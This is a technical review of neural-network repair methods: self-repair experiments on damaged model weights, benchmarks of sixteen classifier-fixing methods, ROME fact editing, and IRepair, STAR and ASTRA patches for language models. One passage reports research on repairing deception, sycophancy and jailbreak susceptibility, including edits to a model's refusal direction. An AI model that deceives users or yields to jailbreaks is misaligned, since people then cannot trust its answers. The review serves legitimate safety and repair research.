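Fan and colleagues damaged copies of the smaller models in the same way and gave each model the same task.

| Model | Undamaged | Damaged copy | After the session | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 9.0% | 0% | no edit | Almost all of its code failed |
| 4B | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | It blamed layer 21, but the damage was in layer 15 |
| 9B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | It never named a matrix |
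| 27B | 58.5% | 0% | 33.0% | It found the matrix in layer 30 |

The 9B model came close to the answer. In a loop that added noise to the copy, its code printed the spread of every matrix of the same kind as the damaged one. The damaged matrix's spread was about eight times as large as any other, but the model did not act on this figure.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability of models to repair themselves emerges with scale, but one repair session per size in one family of models is limited evidence for this. The 27B model's first guess was wrong, and in another session it might have run out of tests before comparing the matrices. They list repeated trials, with damage of different kinds and strengths, as future work.

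"Repairing oneself" is also an overstatement, because the model that did the reasoning was undamaged throughout and only its measurements came from the broken copy. A model that produces broken text could not have run such a session. The experiment is closer to a programmer debugging a colleague's program than to an injured animal healing, one of the paper's own comparisons.

### The same model on its undamaged weights

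The 27B model also tried to improve its own undamaged weights in eight sessions, each starting from the original weights. Its most visible weakness was that many answers ran out of tokens, while nearly all the answers it finished were correct. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit on practice problems withheld from the session, and the model could then withdraw it.

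Five of the eight sessions ended without an edit. In three, the model's own tests rejected everything it tried, and in two it withdrew its edit after the final check. The edits from the other three sessions were tested on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The original model solved 57.2%.

| Session | Edit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A larger time-step bias in 7 layers | +0.5 points (may be chance) |
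| 2 | Part of the output of layer 63 reversed and strengthened along one direction | +4.0 points |
| 8 | A slightly larger time-step bias in 48 layers | +6.6 points |

The time-step bias is a setting in the linear-attention layers, which carry information along the text. According to the model, raising it makes these layers' memory decay faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

These sessions produced a gain of 6.6 points without any training, but they did not locate a fault. The best edit makes the same change in all 48 layers of one type, and the next best changes only layer 63. An edit from an earlier session, which gained 1.1 points, changes only layer 8. All three address the same symptom by changing different layers, much like the many alternative fixes that Humbatova and colleagues found for training programs. The edits were separate attempts, and nobody has shown that their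 gains add up when they are combined.

The final check also predicted gains poorly. It estimated a gain of 2.5 points for both the session 1 and session 8 edits, but the actual gains were 0.5 points for one and 6.6 for the other. The check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, while the later evaluation allowed 16,384.

### Why the noise was easier to find

Training had shaped every weight in the damaged matrix except those in the eight rows of noise. The noise therefore broke a pattern that all the other matrices shared, and a few lines of code could find it without knowing any weight's correct value. Fan and colleagues mention existing tools that repair such faults using checksums or a clean copy. Learned errors lack this contrast between trained and untrained weights, because the same training process produced the weights behind both the right and the wrong answers.

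The size of the damage mattered too. Fan and colleagues had first tried weaker noise on 24 easy problems:

| Spread of the noise | Correct answers | Approximate ratio of largest to median weight |
|---|---|---|
| no noise | 69.8% | 10 |
| 20σ | 70.8% | 140 |
| 60σ | 66.7% | 420 |
| 200σ | 0% | 1,397 |

The ratios for 20σ and 60σ are estimates, scaled down from the measured value for 200σ. At 20σ the damaged matrix would no longer have stood out, since at least one healthy matrix has a ratio of 162.3, but the model also worked as well as before. The model broke only when the noise was strong enough to be obvious in the weights, so the experiment did not include a fault that was both harmful and hidden.

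A backdoor can be hard to detect, but knowing its trigger makes it easier to locate. The network learns the backdoor through ordinary training, so the weights involved need not be unusually large, and the network still passes ordinary tests. Once somebody has found or reconstructed the trigger, however, they can produce as many failing inputs as they like, each paired with an input that is identical except for the trigger. An ordinary fault, such as a classifier mistaking a cat for a dog, comes with no such pairs, no clean network from before the mistake, and no reason to expect unusual weights.

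## Local patches against retraining: a comparison of sixteen methods

A network's ordinary errors come from weights that training produced, so an obvious remedy is more training. Unlike a local patch, retraining does not require finding a faulty weight. The papers that introduced these methods use different networks, data and measures, so they are a poor guide to which approach works better. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests 16 repair methods on the same five image classifiers.

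### Repair by training again

Six of the 16 methods can change the whole network. They differ mainly in how they use the errors to guide training.

Apricot splits the training data into subsets and trains a submodel on each, 20 in all. For an input that the original network gets wrong, some submodels usually give the right answer. Apricot moves the original weights towards those of the submodels that are right and away from those of the submodels that are wrong. If a weight is 0.4 in the original network, 0.6 on average in the successful submodels and 0.3 in the others, Apricot raises it. (This makes sense only if the submodels have a common starting point, because otherwise their weights need not be comparable.)

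For each misclassified image, HUDD makes a heatmap of how relevant the network's internal neurons were to the answer. It then groups images with similar heatmaps. Each group should correspond to one cause of failure, such as an unusual camera angle. HUDD then selects repair-set images that resemble typical members of these groups and retrains the network with them.

FSGMix uses a few misclassified images to estimate what the failures have in common. It then makes two copies of every training image, altered to match that estimate, and continues training on the enlarged set. DeepRepair similarly gives training images the visual style of the failures. In HybridRepair, people label new images in areas where the training data is sparse.

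Editable Training prepares a network for later corrections. Its loss function favours weights that let a few further training steps correct an error, and penalises the damage those steps do to other answers.

I-REPAIR also uses training steps. It compares gradients on failing and correct inputs, picks the weights that matter more for the failures, and trains only those. It is meant for engineers who no longer have the training data and have only a few examples of the errors.

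GenMuNN uses spectrum analysis, an older software engineering technique, to rank weights by how suspicious they are, much as DeepFault ranks neurons. It then mutates the suspicious weights and improves the resulting population of networks with a genetic algorithm, as GenProg had earlier done with programs.

### Sixteen methods out of thirty-six

You et al. searched software engineering and machine learning conferences and journals and found 36 methods for correcting wrong predictions. They dropped one because of its age and 19, including PRDNN, APRNN and NNrepair, because they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt them. The remaining 16 are six of the 11 methods that repair the whole network, two of the 11 that repair layers (REASSURE and 3M-DNN), and eight of the 14 that repair neurons or their weights.

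They tested the methods on these classifiers:

| Images | Classes | Layers | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 8 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 2 | 11 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 42 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| Photographs, some colour and some grey (CIFAR-10S) | 10 | 69 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 249 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

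Each classifier had a repair set as large as its test set. The comparison used a separate validation set to choose the best repaired network, so the test images affected neither the repair nor the choice. Some of the original papers had not kept these sets separate.

### The averages

Sixteen methods on five classifiers make 80 cases, of which 63 produced a usable result. The averages cover only those 63.

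| Methods | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Newly broken inputs | Usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% | 25 of 30 |
| Layer | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% | 6 of 10 |
| Neuron | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% | 32 of 40 |

Whole-network methods repaired about twice as many errors as the others and were the only group to raise accuracy on average. Methods repaired more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 cases. Whole-network methods did so in 10 of 25 cases, and local methods did so in one of 38.

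However, the averages leave out the worst results of retraining. You et al. classed a case as "corrupted" if the repair lowered accuracy by more than 10%, and gave no figures for it. All five corrupted cases come from whole-network methods: three from Editable Training and one each from Apricot and HybridRepair. Counting each as a loss of exactly 10% would lower the whole-network average from +0.17% to about −1.5%, below that of the neuron methods. An engineer who checks a repaired network before using it would discard such a result, so the published average fairly describes the repairs worth keeping, but not the full range of results from running these methods.

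### Counting images instead of percentages

The repair rate and the share of newly broken inputs are not directly comparable because they are percentages of different totals. The paper's formulas divide both by the number of test inputs, but the published figures fit only if the repair rate is a percentage of the original errors.

Arachne's repair and breakage rates on the digits are shares of different totals. The classifier gets 2.1% of the 5,000 test images wrong, which is 105 errors. The repair rate of 12.70% must be a share of these errors, or about 13 images, because 12.70% of all images would be 635, six times the number of errors. The newly broken inputs are 0.41% of all images, or about 20. The patched classifier therefore gets about seven fewer images right, which matches the reported drop in accuracy from 97.90% to 97.75%.

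In general,

change in accuracy = repair rate × error rate before repair − share of newly broken inputs.

An accurate network has few errors to repair and many correct answers to lose. On the digits, Arachne would have needed a repair rate of about 20% just to make up for the images it broke. (Over three runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.21 points, so a small loss and no change at all are hard to tell apart.)

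The published rates allow the same calculation for seven of the eight neuron methods on CIFAR-10, where the classifier started with 689 errors:

| Method | Errors repaired | Images newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | 135 | 368 |
| INNER | 61 | 68 |
| NeuRecover | 47 | 69 |
| Arachne | 37 | 38 |
| CARE | 8 | 18 |
| VeRe | 4 | 3 |
| GenMuNN | 0 | 0 |

Only VeRe comes out ahead, by one image. CARE did much worse here than against planted backdoors, where it removed nearly all of the unwanted behaviour. CARE was designed for backdoors and unfairness, but the difference is also consistent with the idea that ordinary errors, unlike backdoors, often have no weights of their own.

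GenMuNN repaired nothing on four of the five classifiers, including CIFAR-10S, where it ran for 52 hours. This is only weak evidence against spectrum-based ranking of weights, because GenMuNN also strictly limits the size of its mutations, and changes that small might have achieved nothing on any weights.

Apricot did much better on the digits. It repaired about 78 of the 105 errors and caused about 20 new ones, as many as Arachne caused while repairing 13. But on CIFAR-10S it repaired only 2.62% of the errors and lowered accuracy, and it was one of the methods that corrupted the ImageNet classifier.

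### How much a repair changes

The number of weights a method may change does not explain these results well. I-REPAIR is a local method, but it broke 4.05% of the test images on average, while DeepRepair, which trains the whole network further, broke 0.48%. Without I-REPAIR and INNER, which both train their selected weights instead of searching for values, the average for neuron methods falls from 1.7% to about 0.7%.

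The methods with high repair rates all change the network's behaviour a lot. You and colleagues point to a trade-off, and their clearest example is Editable Training, which repaired 36.49% of the errors but caused new errors on 12.39% of the images. The figures appear to come from CIFAR-10S, where they amount to about 1,260 errors repaired and 1,240 introduced. Accuracy hardly changed, although a quarter of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

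The cautious methods, by contrast, repair too little. FSGMix raised accuracy on all five classifiers, but by at most 0.23%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was one or two images. HUDD achieved a better balance on CIFAR-10S, raising accuracy by about 5%, but it also broke 6.59% of the images there. A customer who expects an update to break nothing would still have rejected it.

Repaired and original networks make different mistakes, so keeping both can limit the damage from repair. Soft voting, for instance, averages the two networks' probabilities and picks the label with the highest average. You et al. tried this and four similar techniques on five repaired networks. For Apricot on faces, they report fewer newly broken inputs and smaller losses of fairness and robustness, with overall accuracy still fairly high. This approach requires running two networks, and the researchers concede that it reduces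 the side effects of repair without addressing their cause.

### Where the methods run, and for how long

Five of the eight neuron methods and three of the six whole-network methods gave a usable result on all five classifiers, but neither of the layer methods did. Apart from the five corrupted cases, ten cases failed because the method did not suit the network or the data, and two failed because of problems during the run.

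Many of the mismatches come from assumptions about the network's structure. REASSURE requires three consecutive fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. VeRe can repair such a layer only if it has as many outputs as inputs, so it ran only on CIFAR-10. NeuRecover needs earlier versions of the network, which the researchers did not have for their downloaded ImageNet classifier. They had earlier versions for CIFAR-10S, but these differed too little for NeuRecover to identify any weights. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on ImageNet, even though the researchers had limited it to repairing one part of each network.

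The average running times range from 13 seconds to more than nine days:

| Method | Changes | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | whole network | 13 h 46 min | 227 h 7 min | corrupted |
| HUDD | whole network | 1 min | 6 h 46 min | 12 h 6 min |
| FSGMix | whole network | 9 min | 13 min | 25 h 32 min |
| REASSURE | a layer | 13 s | 4 min | incompatible |
| Arachne | selected weights | 1 min | 19 min | 7 h 41 min |
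| INNER | selected neurons | 35 s | 13 min | 2 h 9 min |
| I-REPAIR | selected weights | 17 min | 36 min | 144 h 30 min |

Local methods are often faster than retraining, but not always. HUDD, which retrains the network, was slightly faster than Arachne on the digits and took a twelfth as long as I-REPAIR on ImageNet. Arachne's run on ImageNet was shorter, but it repaired only about 24 of 7,075 errors and caused about 28 new ones.

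You et al. conclude that current methods work better on small networks. That is probably true, but in their tests the largest network also has the hardest task, with 1,000 classes. Apricot's decline from the digits to CIFAR-10S may be due as much to the images as to the number of layers.

### Robustness and fairness

A repair can make a network easier to fool even when accuracy stays the same, so the researchers attacked each network with adversarial examples before and after repair. Apricot reduced the attack success rate on the digits from about 77% to 23%, and Editable Training reduced it by a similar amount. INNER raised it from about 81% to 99.7%. Arachne made all five classifiers somewhat easier to fool, possibly because it fits the patch to a limited set of errors. Among the retraining methods, HUDD also made every classifier less robust, and Apricot did so on faces and CIFAR-10S.

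(The printed formula for this rate has the same flaw as the one for repairs. It counts only images that the network gets right before the attack and divides by all test images, so it could never exceed the accuracy. After Arachne's repair, the ImageNet classifier has an accuracy of 71.68% and an attack success rate of 84.60%.)

To measure fairness, the researchers compared the probability the network gives to the favourable answer for two groups, such as people of different races. They calculated the difference between the groups separately for inputs whose right answer is favourable and for the rest, then averaged the two differences. For example, if the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.88 in the first comparison and 0.10 and 0.08 in the second, the result is 0.02, which is roughly the face classifier's initial score.

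INNER reduced this gap by 34%, and 3M-DNN increased it by 44%, which the researchers call the most significant loss of fairness. These percentages look large because the gap was small to begin with, and 3M-DNN widened it only from 0.020 to 0.029. On CIFAR-10S, where the groups are colour and grey images, HUDD widened the gap from 0.319 to 0.341, which is a relative increase of just 7% but an absolute increase more than twice that of 3M-DNN. Arachne widened the gap on faces by 11%, and *FairFLRep* (2025), which presents a repair method for unfair networks, also reports that Arachne sometimes makes a network less fair.

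No method was in the best group for accuracy, repair rate, robustness, fairness and newly broken inputs at once.

### Is there still a case for local patches?

Local patches are usually preferred to retraining because they need less data, take less time and change less of the network. The strongest of these arguments is the need for less data. An engineer with a downloaded network and a few dozen errors cannot retrain it as its makers did, and I-REPAIR is designed for that situation. But many local methods also use the training data, and retraining methods such as Apricot need no extra images. Most of the local methods in the study do take less time. However, neuron methods repaired half as many inputs as whole-network methods and broke nearly as many, so changing fewer weights does not necessarily preserve the network's behaviour.

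The comparison may still understate what local patches can do. You et al. tested them on a mixture of all the errors that a classifier makes, which probably have little in common. Arachne did far better when correcting a single type of mistake, such as cats labelled as dogs, which is the more natural use for a small patch. Sohn et al. had also shown that Arachne does less damage when it gives repaired errors less than the default weight. You et al. used the published default settings throughout, although they mention tuning retraining methods on new datasets. If they did not also tune the local methods, the comparison was uneven.

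The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of how much of the network a method changes from the effect of the data it uses. HUDD retrains with images from the repair set, which on CIFAR-10S contains 10,000 images in addition to the 45,000 for training. Some of its gain there may come from training on more examples. The 16 methods do not include ordinary further training on randomly chosen images from the repair set, which would show how much HUDD's selection contributes.

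The evidence about layer methods is even weaker. Their averages come from only six cases, four of them from 3M-DNN in its reduced form, and don't include the provable methods with the best results in their own papers. All the classifiers in the study work on images, and each case was run only three times, although some repair rates vary by several points between runs. In the ImageNet experiment, the validation images came from the network's original training data. They are a poor basis for choosing between repairs, because a repaired network may do well on them without doing well on new images.

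Despite these points, the local methods are still a poor remedy for ordinary errors. On CIFAR-10, the seven neuron methods together corrected 292 errors but introduced 564 new ones, and only VeRe corrected more than it introduced.

### What practitioners do

In *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, You, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 developers from different fields about how they test networks that keep changing. According to You, Mo and colleagues, the interviews revealed two reasons why industry does not use these repair methods. Developers distrust the published results, because each method is tested on its own datasets and in its own way, and some papers use test images to make the repair. They also fear that repairing a network to improve its accuracy will damage its robustness, its fairness or answers that users have come to rely on. The results on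 the five classifiers support both concerns.

For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four researchers with practical experience of debugging networks. One, whose network did badly on names associated with a particular ethnicity, found more data with such names and retrained it. Others checked tensor shapes by hand, printed intermediate values or wrote scripts to log failures. They blamed many failures on badly formatted input data, which no patch to the weights would correct. They were sceptical of tools meant to test, debug and repair in one step, because such tools rely on many assumptions and become unreliable when one fails. Only one of the four had worked on this in industry, so their habits may not be typical of industry.

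Recent repairs to language models also rely mostly on retraining. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised repairs for ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents could use any technique, including direct changes to a model's internal activity. Of their 1,601 proposals, 56% relied mainly on further training with examples of good answers and 28% on training the model to prefer one answer over another. About a quarter added activation steering, which strengthens or weakens a direction in the hidden state that is associated with a behaviour. The repairs against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, came closest to a local patch because the agents combined training with edits to the direction associated with refusing.

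The best repairs reduced all ten kinds of behaviour on tests that the agents had not seen, so retraining works for these problems. The agents largely followed the existing literature, and nobody compared retraining with local patches, so the results don't show that a local patch would fail. The repaired model also became worse at following precise instructions in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Every drop passed the researchers' statistical check, which could detect only losses above roughly 11 to 13 points.

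## Language models: whether the source of a failure is the place to patch it

One wrong fact, or repeated calls to a function that a library has removed, hardly justifies retraining a language model. For errors this specific, researchers have looked for the weights responsible for the wrong answer and changed only those. Their methods mostly assume that the source of a failure is also the place to patch it. Researchers have tested that assumption most directly in language models.

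### What a layer adds

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens, for instance from "Space" and "Needle" to the words that follow them. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Its neurons respond to patterns in the hidden state, and every active neuron adds its own list of numbers, the write vector, to that state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *k*₁*w*₁ + *k*₂*w*₂ + …

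Here *k*₁ is the activation of the first neuron and *w*₁ is its write vector. The write vectors are the columns of the block's output matrix. Because the layers only add to the hidden state, interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the stream with that token's direction, then picks the token with the highest score.

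### Tracing and editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a way to locate a fact and a way to change it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To locate a fact, causal tracing runs the model three times. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
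2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the values from the normal run. If "Seattle" recovers, that place carries information about the fact.

The third step usually restores several neighbouring layers at once. The result is

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (normal probability − noisy probability).

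If restoring one place raises the probability of "Seattle" to 50%, the effect is (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54. Averaged over many facts, the effect of the feed-forward blocks is largest in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

The editing method is ROME, short for rank-one model editing. It treats an output matrix as a memory that turns keys into values, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

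1. Run the prompt and record the activations that enter the output matrix of the chosen layer at the last token of "Space Needle". This list is the key, *k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output of that matrix, the value *v*, which would make the model answer "Paris". The weights stay as they are for now.
3. Change the matrix *W* so that it turns *k* into *v*.

The smallest change that does this is

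new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

The added part is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes it in the same form. For example, suppose a matrix returns every pair of numbers unchanged, and the edit should make it return the value (2, 6) for the key (2, 1). The edit does this by adding twice the first input plus the second input to the second output. The input (1, −2) still comes out unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, but (1, 0) becomes (1, 2), which is unintended. To limit such side effects, ROME adjusts the formula with statistics about the keys that occur in a large body of text.

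Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with false replacements, using 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J installed every new fact but spoiled the answers to nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects. With ROME, the new fact also held when prompts were reworded, and answers about similar subjects were largely unaffected. Its edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers. Because causal tracing had identified the same locations, Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood where the model stores facts.

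### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

That agreement holds for averages over many facts, and Hase and colleagues checked whether it also holds for individual ones. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and used ROME to insert a false answer in each of nine layers, starting from the original model each time. They scored each edit by

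rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before it) / (1 − its probability before the edit).

An edit that raises "Paris" from 2% to 98% scores 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.98.

In layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the score was slightly lower for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the scores they could predict:

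| Prediction from | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| the edited layer | 94.7% |
| the tracing effect | 1.6% |
| both | 94.8% |

The result also held for scores that vary more than those in this table, where ROME's average was above 96% in every layer except the last. Scores that high left little variation for tracing to explain, and the layer may matter so much here only because the last one works badly. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening a correct one. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so there was much more left to explain, but the tracing effect added at most 3.2 points. It added only about 3 points even on the task where the model had to give the right answer despite the noise that causal tracing uses.

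"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concludes that causal tracing finds where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas an editor needs to know where a change would alter the answer. The paper still credits tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average. The evidence comes from short English statements and two models that are small by current standards, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

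Some users of ROME now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, edits the layer that a software library suggests by default.

### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream makes this plausible. Suppose that "Seattle" beats "Paris" by 6 points, with 4 from layer 5, 2 from layer 17 and none from layer 20. An edit that makes layer 20 add 7 points for "Paris" still changes the answer, although the old fact stays in layers 5 and 17. An edit in layer 3 can also change the answer, because the later layers read the changed stream and may no longer retrieve "Seattle" from it.

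Rearranging the layers of a transformer badly damages its performance, so each layer evidently depends on receiving the right information from the ones before. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis seems at odds with this and leave the question open.

Layers can also compensate for one another. Suppose that layer 17 adds 2 points for "Seattle" when the stream already favours it, but 5 points when it does not. Switching off layer 5 then lowers the lead only from 6 to 5, although layer 5 had been contributing 4 points. Researchers have seen something similar in GPT-2. When they switched off certain attention heads, which are parts of the attention block, other heads that had contributed little before made up for much of the loss. So an experiment that removes one part at a time can miss a part that matters. Compensation can also make a repair fail, because after a patch deletes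 wrong information from one layer, another layer may still supply it.

### Training one layer at a time: IRepair

If an error can move or reappear in this way, a repair method could look for it again at every step. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, do this with an idea from program slicing, which reduces a program to the statements that can affect a chosen value. Their aim is to make language models produce less toxic text. IRepair repeats the following steps:

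1. Take a few prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a harmless one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the toxic continuations. A layer's sensitivity is the square root of the sum of its squared gradient entries.
3. Train only the most sensitive layer on the harmless continuations, and leave the others alone until the next batch.

A second version adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. The table gives averages for GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better in both columns.

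| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Training the whole model on harmless text | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| The same with the penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with the penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 |

DPO trains the whole model to prefer the harmless continuation to the toxic one. IRepair beats it on both measures, but with learning rates 10 to 20 times those for the corresponding whole-model training. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned each method's rate separately, and they argue that high learning rates do less harm when most of the model stays fixed. They ran each experiment with only one random seed. The three models date from 2019 to 2021 and have at most 1.6 billion weights, so it's unclear whether the result would hold for a current model.

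According to the abstract of the IRepair paper, the top fifth of layers has 773% more "error density" than the rest, but the main text's figures for the three models are 121%, 245% and 1,138%, which average about 501%. More importantly, "error density" here means average sensitivity to toxic text, measured from gradients rather than by counting errors. Imtiaz and colleagues give no matching figures for harmless text, so the same layers might be sensitive to any text.

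Their comparison of ways to choose the layer is better evidence:

| Layer to train | Toxicity | Toxicity with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive, chosen for each batch | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Least sensitive, chosen for each batch | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| Most sensitive before the repair, then fixed | 40.9 | 28.0 |

Sensitivity clearly matters when IRepair updates its choice of layer. GenProg and Arachne instead locate a fault once and then repair it. Doing the same with the most sensitive layer hardly worked without the penalty. With the penalty, it succeeded on GPT-2 XL, where one layer stood out, and failed on the other two models. Part of IRepair's advantage may come from spreading the training over several layers. The comparison doesn't include training a random layer for each batch, which would have tested this.

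### The choice of examples

A repair also depends on the examples it learns from. In *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, Li and Wang (2025) ran IRepair and the methods earlier compared with it on half of the same repair data, selecting that half in five different ways. They used the same three models as well as Pythia, which has 2.8 billion weights.

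Training the whole of GPT-2 XL on harmless text led to very different levels of toxicity depending on the choice of examples. Toxicity was 10.79% with K-Center, which picks examples as unlike one another as possible, and 27.70% with CCS, which samples evenly across levels of difficulty. With DPO, it varied much less, between 36% and 41%, perhaps because DPO learns from the contrast within each pair of preferred and rejected responses.

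Training the whole model did better than IRepair with the penalty, whose best result on this model was 17.35%. In the IRepair paper, IRepair did better, with 4.7 against 39.7 for whole-model training. The absolute figures are not comparable, because Li and Wang tested with 50 prompts and Imtiaz and colleagues with 1,199. Even so, IRepair's lead is weak support for localisation, because it disappeared when other researchers chose the examples.

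Li and Wang recommend their own selection method, SAPS, which groups similar examples and takes those farthest from the centre of each group. To compare selections, they use

relative repair = toxicity removed with the subset / toxicity removed with all the data.

If training on the full data lowers toxicity from 40% to 20% and training on a subset lowers it to 10%, the subset's relative repair is 150%. On Pythia, with whole-model training, relative repair ranged from 27% to 160%. With the penalty added, a random half of the data reached 238%. Discarding examples at random is unlikely to more than double the effect, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

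### Patching "buggy neurons": STAR

In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present STAR, a method for repairing code-writing models at the level of single neurons. A failure is a position where the model scores a wrong token above the right one. They call a neuron "buggy" if it is both critical to the failure and useful for correcting it, and they look for such neurons by multiplying each activation by its gradient. This definition combines the two questions that Hase and colleagues separated.

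STAR first ranks the layers by switching off each one in turn and measuring the change in the loss. It then selects the highest-scoring neurons in the chosen layers and changes their weights to move the hidden state away from the wrong token's direction and towards the right token's. A formula gives the size of each weight change, and the gradient determines whether the weight goes up or down.

Gu, Chen and colleagues repaired CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder2-7B and OpenCoder-8B on Python, assembly and shell commands. In the Python task, CodeLlama got 76.6% of the tokens right before repair, 90.9% after ordinary gradient descent and 94.9% after STAR. On OpenCoder, both methods reached 99.7%. These figures cover only the examples used for the repairs, so they don't measure whether the repairs generalise.

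A separate test measures generalisation and specificity. Generalisation is how much a repair improves related examples with the same correct token, and specificity is how well it leaves unrelated examples unchanged. The best score on each is 1. MINT, an earlier method from the same group, patches one neuron at a time.

| Model | MINT: generalisation, specificity | Gradient descent: generalisation, specificity | STAR: generalisation, specificity |
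|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.04 | 0.93, 0.11 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.34 | 0.93, 0.68 |
| OpenCoder | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.53 | 0.38, 0.89 |

MINT's repairs leave unrelated examples unchanged, but they don't carry over to related ones. STAR balances these two goals well only on StarCoder2. On CodeLlama, it disturbs unrelated predictions almost as much as gradient descent does, and a version of STAR limited to very few neurons behaves much like MINT. If "buggy" neurons were responsible for one failure and little else, changing them should have fixed related examples without disturbing unrelated ones. Superposition would explain why it doesn't, since each neuron takes part in many features.

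### Blamed neurons and useful neurons: ASTRA

In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much the neurons that a method identifies as the source of a failure differ from those best suited to correcting it. The failures they study are outdated library calls. In one example, a new release has removed the parameter `loop` from the function `wait_for`, but the model still passes it, writing a comma where it should close the parenthesis.

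The model's choice depends on the lead, which is the parenthesis's score minus the comma's. Let *c* be the difference between the two tokens' directions. A neuron with activation *k* and write vector *w* contributes *k*(*c*·*w*)/*s* to the lead, where *s* is a scaling factor that the model applies at the end. The neuron's blame score is

score = sum over all failing tokens of |*k*(*c*·*w*)/*s*|.

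If *s* is 1, a neuron with an activation of 2 scores 6 when its *c*·*w* is −3 and 0 when its *c*·*w* is 0.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the patch that corrects every failing token with the least weighted change when all the neurons in a layer may change. The neurons that contribute most to this patch are its "natural carriers". They then compared the top of this list with the top of the blame ranking:

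overlap = neurons on both lists / neurons on at least one list.

The average overlap was between 0.15 and 0.20 for every combination of model and programming language, and it did not exceed 0.29 in any of the 1,332 cases. For lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.15 to 0.20 means the two lists share about 26% to 33% of their neurons, compared with about 4% for two random lists. Blame therefore predicts where a patch can go better than chance, but still poorly.

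The difference follows from the formulas. A neuron can be patched to correct the failure if it is active on the failing tokens and quiet on other text. Its current output doesn't matter, because the patch will change it. The second neuron above doesn't contribute to the failure, since it writes nothing about the comma or the parenthesis, but it is as active as the first and could be patched equally well. Layer 20 in the Space Needle example was a similar case.

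Some of the gap therefore comes from how the researchers defined the two lists. They also stress that the natural carriers are the result of a calculation and not a ground truth. A different rule for the smallest patch would produce different carriers.

### Solving for the patch

Gu, Zhang and colleagues' own method, ASTRA, patches the neurons with the highest blame scores instead of the natural carriers. This can work because many different sets of neurons can carry a correction.

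Suppose that the closing parenthesis trails the comma by 1 point. ASTRA requires a lead of 5 points, so that the repair survives a change in the prompt's wording, which leaves a deficit of 6. Let *d* be the direction that raises the lead by one point with the least change to the scores of all tokens. If the two chosen neurons have activations of 2 and 1, ASTRA changes their write vectors by 2λ*d* and λ*d*. The lead then rises by

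2 × 2λ + 1 × λ = 5λ,

so λ is 1.2, and the write vectors change by 2.4*d* and 1.2*d*.

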